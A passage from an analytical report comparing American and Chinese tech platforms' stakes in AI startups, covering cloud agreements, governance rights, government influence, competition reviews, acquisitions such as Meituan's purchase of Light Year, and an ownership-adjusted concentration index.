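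Most of that exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026, when the companies amended the agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others and sell all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). New products normally still reach Azure first. OpenAI also keeps paying Microsoft a percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI two months earlier, and had an obvious interest in selling OpenAI's models on its own cloud.

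No Chinese platform is known to have a licence like Microsoft's, or a right to part of a startup's total revenue. Such rights matter less in China because several leading developers publish their models' weights, so platforms can use the models without buying shares. Tencent put DeepSeek's model into Yuanbao more than a year before it owned any of DeepSeek. However, Moonshot has asked large cloud companies to pay if they sell access to its biggest model.

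Anthropic gets a much larger share of its revenue through its cloud partners than MiniMax gets from Alibaba. Lichtenberg reports that customers who bought Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. The clouds keep a fee on each sale. MiniMax's sales to Alibaba were 0.4% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's counts sales to the clouds' customers and MiniMax's counts sales to Alibaba itself, but fees and differing definitions are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

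One reason is that the American investors sell mainly to businesses, which often want a choice of models from a supplier they already use. A cloud company can earn a fee on Claude even when a customer has rejected the cloud company's own model. Alibaba earns fees on Kimi in the same way through Model Studio, but Chinese developers earn much less from businesses. In consumer apps, where Alibaba and Tencent are strongest, a platform would rather keep people using its own chatbot.

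Relying on cloud companies for sales carries risks. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that they could put their own need for chips first. MiniMax faces a similar problem as a customer of Alibaba's cloud, but it doesn't depend on Alibaba for sales.

### Votes and board seats

Alibaba has more formal power at MiniMax than Amazon or Google has at Anthropic. It has few votes, but one of its executives sits on MiniMax's board. Amazon and Google hold only non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. Among the Chinese deals, DeepSeek's looks most like Anthropic's,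 because commercial investors in DeepSeek also have no votes.

Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board either. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board for a few months but gave up the position in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that an investor can have considerable influence without votes. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to join him, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Microsoft's offer was credible because it had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. Alibaba could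 also offer MiniMax's researchers jobs and computers, but it has no known right to take over the company's unpublished work.

### Rival backers

American laboratories no longer closely fit a common contrast between the two countries, in which each American laboratory has one powerful backer while Chinese platforms spread small sums across many startups. The contrast was roughly true in early 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only large technology backer.

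Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic and builds Gemini, which competes with Claude for business customers. Amazon, which sells its own Nova models, has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and promised nearly three times as much to OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June. The chipmaker Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February and $10 billion to Anthropic in November.

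The sums invested are still much larger in the United States. Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI is about 17 times what Tencent has paid for its DeepSeek shares. But the Chinese stakes aren't always small as percentages. Alibaba's original 36% stake in Moonshot, which cost only $0.8 billion, was larger than Microsoft's current share of OpenAI.

Chinese platforms back more AI developers than American cloud companies do. Tencent has invested in six of the seven leading Chinese startups, while the American companies have concentrated on two laboratories. One reason is that half a dozen credible Chinese startups were raising their first large rounds in 2023 and 2024, when a few hundred million dollars could buy a meaningful share of one. By 2026, a few percent of Anthropic cost tens of billions of dollars.

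Siegler calls the American stakes "clear hedges" against the failure of the companies' own AI. This argument is stronger for Google than for Alibaba. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google gains on its Anthropic shares, collects rent averaging at least $16.5 billion a year and keeps a fee on the Claude subscriptions it sells. Most of this protection comes from the contracts, because Google's 13.4% stake alone would return only about an eighth of any value that moved from Gemini to Anthropic.

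### Is the American side more open?

Far more is public about the American contracts than the Chinese ones, but much of it appeared only when Anthropic filed to list in October 2026. In June, outsiders still had to estimate Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which they put in the "mid-to-high teens", according to Fortune (2026). They still have to estimate Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, which hasn't published a prospectus. MiniMax's listing, by contrast, revealed Alibaba's votes, board seat and cloud sales in detail. The amount disclosed therefore depends at least as much on listing as on a company's country.

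American disclosure also has gaps. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business or financial relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

### Two kinds of government influence

China's government influences AI startups through state funds, local subsidies and approval of company structures, and it decides which chatbots may be released to the public. The US government isn't known to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, though it was willing to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Foreign governments have invested in both laboratories. Abu Dhabi's MGX has backed OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has backed Anthropic.

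The American government has relied more on its powers as a regulator and customer. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary system that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

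Washington can also apply pressure through its purchasing. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a California court ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that an appeals court upheld a second designation, made under a different law, in September.

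In practice, both the Chinese and American governments can keep a model off the market without owning shares in its developer, and both have interfered with individual companies. China controls more of what a chatbot may say, because its security assessment covers politically sensitive answers. Its controls are also a normal part of launching a public chatbot, whereas the American system is officially voluntary and covers only the leading models.

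The clearest difference is how a company can challenge a government decision. Anthropic sued the US government twice and won once, and the judges gave their reasons in both cases. China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus was one sentence long. However, lawsuits can be too slow to help. Anthropic's models were off the market for more than two weeks in June, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer.

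Shareholdings are a poor measure of state influence. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese AI startups can use, which affects the startups more than most of their shareholders do. If influence means the ability to stop a company's plans, counting state-owned shares would greatly understate the American government's influence.

### What the competition authorities did

Western competition authorities examined the American partnerships closely between 2023 and 2025 but didn't block any of them.

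| Authority | Partnership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | June 2024: no lasting control, so merger rules didn't apply |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too low |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no material influence |
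| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | All three | January 2025: staff report, with no finding that anyone broke the law |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: influence since 2019, but no later step up to control |

The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over information about their deals. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had received shares and rights to revenue, and in some cases consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The staff were concerned that the deals could make computing and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costly for developers to change clouds, and let the cloud companies learn rivals' secrets.

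Lock-in has since come to look like less of a risk, now that OpenAI can sell through any cloud and Anthropic uses several. But Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that its cloud partners may use what they learn to compete with it, which strengthens the concern about secrets. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments also show how much future computing one developer can reserve, though they don't prove that smaller developers have lacked computing.

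The European and British authorities mostly ended their reviews because the partnerships involved too little control or too few sales, the same reasons Alibaba's and Tencent's stakes fell outside Chinese merger law. The main difference is that the European and British authorities investigated and announced their conclusions, while China's regulator isn't publicly known to have examined any platform's stake in the seven startups.

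British law would have made Alibaba's 2024 purchase of Moonshot shares easier to question because it covers "material influence", a lower standard than control. A holding of more than 25% of the votes usually meets that standard, so Alibaba's 36% stake would have met it if the shares carried ordinary votes. The deal might still have escaped review because Moonshot's sales were tiny, as Amazon's investment in Anthropic did.

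On paper, American law covers more minority investments than Chinese law does. Section 7 of the Clayton Act can prohibit the purchase of any part of a company's shares if the effect may be to reduce competition substantially. The buyer need not gain control, and there is no minimum level of sales, but purely passive investments are exempt. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied the section to the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The court found that the shareholding had helped du Pont win the carmaker's business.

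A cloud company that owns part of its customer is in a similar position to du Pont. But unlike du Pont's shares, Amazon's and Google's carry no votes, so it would be harder to show that the shares themselves won them Anthropic's orders. Under American rules, buyers of non-voting shares also generally don't have to report large purchases in advance. An authority bringing such a case would probably have to rely on the contracts signed alongside the investments, which Anthropic has published only with the most important numbers blacked out.

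## Acquisitions, withdrawals and the question of consolidation

No platform has bought DeepSeek or any of the six tigers. The clearest case of a platform buying a Chinese model startup outright is Meituan, which took over Light Year in June 2023 because the founder fell ill. Two of the tigers, 01.AI and Baichuan, have since stopped competing to build the best general-purpose models, and Alibaba took on much of 01.AI's research team. But the number of independent developers has stayed at five since early 2025, and it is hard to show that the platforms' stakes caused any developer to drop out.

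### Meituan's purchase of Light Year

Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, started Light Year in early 2023 and pledged $50 million to build "China's OpenAI", according to Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025). Investors soon added about $234 million. On 25 June, Meituan announced in *Resignation of a Non-Executive Director and an Authorized Representative* (2023) that Wang was leaving its board for health reasons. Four days later it agreed to buy Light Year, which was four months old and had about 70 staff, according to TechNode's *Meituan purchases co-founder’s AI firm Light Year* (2023).

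The payments appear in Meituan's *Connected Transactions* (2023):

| Seller | Share of Light Year's offshore parent | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Huiwen | 76.72% | 1 yuan |
| Wang Xing, Meituan's chief executive | 0.43% | $5.0 million |
| HongShan | 2.44% | $28.0 million |
| Other investors | 20.41% | $200.7 million |

Light Year's investors got back only the $233.7 million they had paid for 23.28% of the company. That price had valued the company at about $1 billion and Wang Huiwen's shares at about $770 million. The one yuan he received was for Light Year's Chinese company.

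Meituan also took on 366.9 million yuan (about $51 million) of Light Year's convertible bonds. In return it got a company with about $285 million in net cash. Net cash normally means cash after subtracting debts, in which case Meituan received more money than it paid for the shares:

$285.0 million − $233.7 million = $51.3 million

That difference nearly equals the value of the bonds, so the $285 million may instead be the cash before repaying them. Meituan would then have roughly broken even, and on either reading it paid essentially nothing, on net, for the staff and technology.

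Several people were on both sides of the deal. Wang Huiwen had been a Meituan director until that week, Wang Xing ran Meituan, and Neil Shen, who controlled HongShan, sat on its board. The purchase was therefore a connected transaction under Hong Kong's rules, and Wang Xing and Shen abstained from the board vote. Because the insiders' part of the deal came to less than 5% of Meituan on the exchange's size tests, Meituan had to announce it but didn't need shareholder approval.

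Meituan said it wanted Light Year's technology and talent. *Meituan Settles Biggest AIGC Deal in China* (Li, 2023) says the purchase was also a bailout, because the startup had suddenly lost its leader. The terms support this. A founder with a choice would hardly give up three-quarters of a billion-dollar company for one yuan, and Meituan had little to lose by taking over a company with ample cash.

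Light Year is therefore a poor example of a platform turning a minority stake into a takeover. Meituan's chief executive had invested personally, but Meituan itself wasn't among the sellers. The case is also weak evidence about merger law, since Light Year was so new that its sales were almost certainly far below the filing threshold.

### What became of the team

Meituan got less of Light Year's expertise than the headlines suggested. In April 2023 Light Year had bought into OneFlow, which made software for training AI models, but it held only 46.5% of the shares. OneFlow's founder, Yuan Jinhui, owned more than half, with 34.6% held directly and about 17.8% through a partnership. By August Yuan had launched a new business, SiliconCloud, with Wang Huiwen as an adviser and investor, according to KrASIA's *Meituan co-founder returns to lead company’s AI ambitions*.

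In April, TechNode's *Light Year founder Wang Huiwen returns to Meituan as part-time consultant* (2024) reported that Wang had recovered and gone back to Meituan in that role. Later that year he was running GN06, a team that developed chatbots and AI companions separately from Meituan's existing large-model team. GN06's main product was Wow, an app for creating and talking to AI characters.

That separation makes it hard to trace Meituan's LongCat models back to Light Year. Meituan set up the LongCat team in 2023, the year it bought Light Year, and some of Light Year's researchers may have joined it. But the team that kept Light Year's name inside Meituan was making apps. In late 2025, Meituan restructured GN06 and moved Light Year's former head to another post while prioritizing its own large models, according to KrASIA's *Meituan hires top talent Pan Xin as it doubles down on AI* (2025).

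Meituan's LongCat models have become serious competitors to the startups. The first, released on 1 September 2025, has 560 billion parameters, and LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026, has 1.6 trillion. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Standard's *China’s Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan had earlier taken over an independent developer, but that is probably not why it began developing its own models.

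### 01.AI hands its largest models to Alibaba

In an October interview with TMTPost (2024), 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that high costs might leave fewer companies doing pre-training. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. He added that money and chips wouldn't be a problem for the six tigers if they had enough talent and determination.

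Two months later 01.AI gave up training the largest models. In mid-December it told its pre-training and computing teams that their jobs were changing. By the end of the month, the pre-training staff had offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba laboratory that develops Qwen, and the computing staff had offers from Alibaba Cloud. On 2 January 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba announced a joint laboratory.

In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, Lee said Alibaba would lead the laboratory and train very large models, while 01.AI would make smaller, cheaper ones trained on the large models' outputs. 01.AI would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning, the model it had released that autumn.

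Accounts disagree on whether Alibaba paid for the team. People close to the deal said the companies had agreed a price for about 60 pre-training staff, according to Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*. Lee called the rumours of a sale completely false. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) describes layoffs followed by job offers, with no purchase of the company. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Alibaba could have compensated 01.AI for releasing its staff without buying any part of the business.

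Microsoft did something similar in March 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the American startup Inflection and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal amounted to a merger but allowed it. A count of acquired companies would leave out both deals, even though each meant one fewer developer competing to build leading models.

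Alibaba's stake in 01.AI probably made the arrangement easier. Lee called Alibaba a "major investor", and the two had been discussing the laboratory for some time. But Alibaba could have offered the researchers jobs without owning any shares. Lee cited cost, saying "It's clear that only tech giants can afford to pursue this path." He had an obvious interest in presenting a retreat as a strategy, but 01.AI's 2024 revenue of a little over 100 million yuan ($14 million) supports his explanation.

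Caixin Global dates 01.AI's withdrawal to mid-2024, when the company turned towards selling AI to particular industries. December is the better date for the end of its frontier work, because 01.AI kept its pre-training team until then. It now supplies software to companies and governments, and has built products around DeepSeek's models. One contract, with an industrial zone in the city of Neijiang, is worth over 150 million yuan, which is more than 01.AI's confirmed revenue for 2024.

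### Baichuan turns to medicine

Baichuan withdrew from general models more gradually. It began cutting its spending on them at the end of 2024, according to Caixin Global. In February 2025 it published *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a paper on a series of models designed for medicine from the start rather than adapted from a general model. The following month DoNews reported that Baichuan was focusing entirely on medicine, had abandoned its enterprise business, and had stopped training new general models.

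Baichuan still had 3 billion yuan in cash in January 2026, a year and a half after completing its 5 billion yuan funding round, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Founder Signals Possible 2027 IPO* (2026). That was enough to pay for another general model, but it was less than 2% of what ByteDance planned to spend on AI that year, and Baichuan had little prospect of keeping up with the platforms for long.

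Baichuan has done well in its narrower field. According to *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026), the company's M4 model scored 68.6 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, more than 10 points above GPT-5.5. M4 went into service on Shandong province's health AI platform in November 2026.

Baichuan's co-founders didn't all join platforms, either. One started a company that makes an AI radio app. TMTPost reported that by July 2026 the last co-founder other than Wang Xiaochuan had left to become president of a listed data company. No platform that backed Baichuan is known to have taken over its general-model team the way Alibaba took over 01.AI's.

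### Five independent developers

The table shows which of the seven startups were still training large general-purpose models.

| Startup | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StepFun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baichuan | Cutting back | No | No |
| 01.AI | No | No | No |
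| Total | 5 or 6 | 5 | 5 |

Caixin Global counted four of the six tigers as still competing at the end of 2025, and adding DeepSeek makes five. WireScreen listed the same five in August 2026. None of the five had announced a withdrawal by early December.

"Independent" here means only that no platform controls the company, and all five now have a platform among their shareholders. The count also leaves out many smaller companies, including most of those in the "battle of a hundred models". These may have given up without anyone reporting it.

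More large companies have meanwhile started making models. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu were already doing so in 2024, and Meituan and Xiaomi have since launched their own, as Gordon noted. Including the startups, there were eleven developers in both mid-2024 and December 2026, but the number of independent companies among them fell from seven to five.

### How a stake in a rival weakens competition

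Economists have a theory of why such stakes might matter even when they carry no votes. Suppose a platform earns profit A from its own models and owns a fraction b of a rival that earns profit B. The platform's gain is:

A + bB

A platform that owns a stake in a rival bears part of the rival's losses, so it has less reason than a platform with no stake to take the rival's customers.

For example, a price cut might increase the platform's profit by 10 million yuan and reduce the rival's by 40 million. The rival loses more than the platform gains because it has to lower its own prices in response, and the difference goes to customers.

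| Platform's stake in the rival | Platform's gain from the price cut (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 11.36%, like Alibaba's in MiniMax | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 |
| 20%, like Alibaba's estimated stake in Moonshot | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| 36%, like Alibaba's original stake in Moonshot | 10 − 14.4 = −4.4 |

Only the platform with 36% would keep its prices up. The others would still cut them, but with less to gain.

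Competition authorities usually measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. This is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten companies with 10% each. If two companies with shares s₁ and s₂ merge, the index rises by:

(s₁ + s₂)² − s₁² − s₂² = 2s₁s₂

In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop built on earlier work to develop a modified version of the index that accounts for partial stakes. It comes from a model in which each company chooses how much to sell, and more sales by any company lower the market price. A company with a large market share holds back more, because the lower price applies to everything it sells. Its profit margin is therefore proportional to its share, s₁.

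A company that owns part of a rival also loses a little when the price falls on the rival's sales. Its margin becomes proportional to s₁ + bs₂. The index weights each company's margin by its market share, so the stake adds:

s₁ × bs₂ = bs₁s₂

A merger raises the concentration index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares because both start to compete less aggressively. With a non-voting stake, only the investor does, and only in proportion to the size of its holding.

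Suppose Qwen had 20% of a market, MiniMax had 10%, and Alibaba owned 11.36% of MiniMax. These market shares are invented. The increases would be:

Stake: 0.1136 × 20 × 10 = 23 points

Merger: 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points

Under American merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800. A full merger could easily meet that test, but Alibaba's stake would fall far short of it.

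Control would change the answer completely. Imagine that Alibaba owned the same 11.36% but could run MiniMax purely for its own benefit. It would want MiniMax to raise its prices and drive customers to Qwen, because Alibaba would keep all of Qwen's gain and bear only about a ninth of MiniMax's loss. In this extreme case, the index rises by:

(b + 1/b) × s₁s₂ = (0.1136 + 8.803) × 200 = 1,783 points

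That is more than four times the increase from a merger. Yan Junjie's votes, and the duty MiniMax's directors owe to the company, keep Alibaba far from this position. So the founders' control protects their jobs and also keeps the platforms' stakes from doing much harm to competition.

### Where the model breaks down

These calculations depend on stable market shares, which Chinese AI doesn't have. Kimi lost 73% of its monthly users in less than a year. If MiniMax's hypothetical 10% share also fell by 73%, the effect of Alibaba's stake would drop from 23 points to 6. It is also unclear which market to measure, because DeepSeek has a huge audience but earned little from it in 2025, while MiniMax made most of its money abroad.

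Free models are another problem for the theory. If Alibaba and MiniMax both raised their prices, customers could download a DeepSeek model and pay only for the computing to run it. This limits what any developer can gain by competing less hard.

The limit may be getting weaker. Gordon reported that by April 2026 Alibaba and Zhipu had kept some of their newest models closed, at least at first, and that both had raised prices. Alibaba was an early investor in Zhipu, so this is roughly what the theory predicts. But Baidu, which has no known stake in Zhipu, was also raising its prices, and a shortage of chips is enough to explain all three companies' increases.

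The formula also leaves out what Alibaba earns by supplying its rivals. MiniMax bought $75.6 million of cloud services from Alibaba in the first half of 2026. At a 60% margin, Alibaba made about $45 million in gross profit on those sales. Alibaba's shares entitle it to 11.36% of MiniMax's profit, but MiniMax has been losing money, and Alibaba's portion of the 2025 adjusted loss would be about $29 million.

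For now, Alibaba has a stronger reason to want MiniMax as a healthy customer than as a profitable investment, leaving aside the market value of its shares. A cloud company with no stake would have the same reason to want a healthy customer. But a supplier can also do things the model leaves out, such as giving its own researchers the best chips. The 23 points could therefore understate the danger from the whole relationship, even if they overstate the danger from the shares.

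### Have the stakes sped up consolidation?

There is little sign that owning shares has made the platforms compete less aggressively with the startups. Within months of leading Moonshot's $1 billion round, Alibaba announced a chatbot that could read longer texts than Moonshot's Kimi, and the platforms began a price war in May 2024. Alibaba then owned more than a third of Moonshot and about a sixth of MiniMax, which in theory gave it more reason than any other platform to avoid such a war.

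The pattern of withdrawals doesn't settle the matter. Alibaba had invested in five of the seven startups, and both of those that withdrew were among the five. That sounds suspicious, but if chance alone had picked two of the seven, both would have been Alibaba investments nearly half the time:

5/7 × 4/6 = 48%

01.AI is the best evidence that a stake can hasten a withdrawal, because its investor took in the team and now trains the large models in its place. Even there, the platforms' spending probably mattered more than their shareholding, since Lee said he stopped because of the cost of keeping up with them. DeepSeek also contributed, because companies found it harder to justify training their own models once they could build products on a strong free one.

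In February 2025 Li Feifei, a vice-president of Alibaba's cloud business (not the Stanford scientist of the same name), predicted that the industry would consolidate and only a handful of companies in the world would continue large-scale pre-training, according to TMTPost's *AI Enters 'System Battle' Phase, Pretraining to Become an Oligopoly* (2025). He argued that no AI company yet had a business that could pay for itself. Almost two years later, about a dozen companies in China alone still do large-scale pre-training.

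The case that the stakes kept startups alive is strongest for 2023 and 2024. Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot when its chatbot had no paid subscriptions, probably more than half of what the company had raised by August 2024. Other investors might have provided the money instead, but China has less venture capital than Silicon Valley. Without Alibaba, Moonshot would at least have had to train its models with much less computing power.

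By 2026 the startups had many more sources of money. The amounts below leave out Moonshot's undisclosed October round and anything StepFun raised.

| Startup | Raised in 2026 ($ billion, approximate) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 |
| Moonshot | 6.9 |
| MiniMax | 2.6 |
| Zhipu | 0.6 |
| Total | 33 |

The platforms' known contributions come to about $3.5 billion, most of it Tencent's investment in DeepSeek. That is roughly a tenth of the total. The true figure is higher, since many investors haven't said how much they put in. Still, the startups clearly no longer depended mainly on the platforms to survive.

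This funding has delayed consolidation but may not prevent it. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, by Gordon's figures, which is more than it raised when it listed, though part of the loss may be an accounting charge rather than cash. Investors' enthusiasm can also fade quickly. MiniMax's shares closed at HK$911.5 on 20 April 2026, according to Lin, and in July the company sold new shares at HK$268, 71% lower. It still raised about $2 billion that month. If a startup had to raise money after a similar fall and had no model that excited people, the platforms might be the only ones willing to fund it.

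If that happens, 01.AI is a more likely precedent than Light Year. Buying a whole company means paying its other shareholders and, now that sales are growing, perhaps waiting for merger approval. Hiring the researchers is cheaper and quicker, and a platform that already rents computers to the startup can offer them the same machines.
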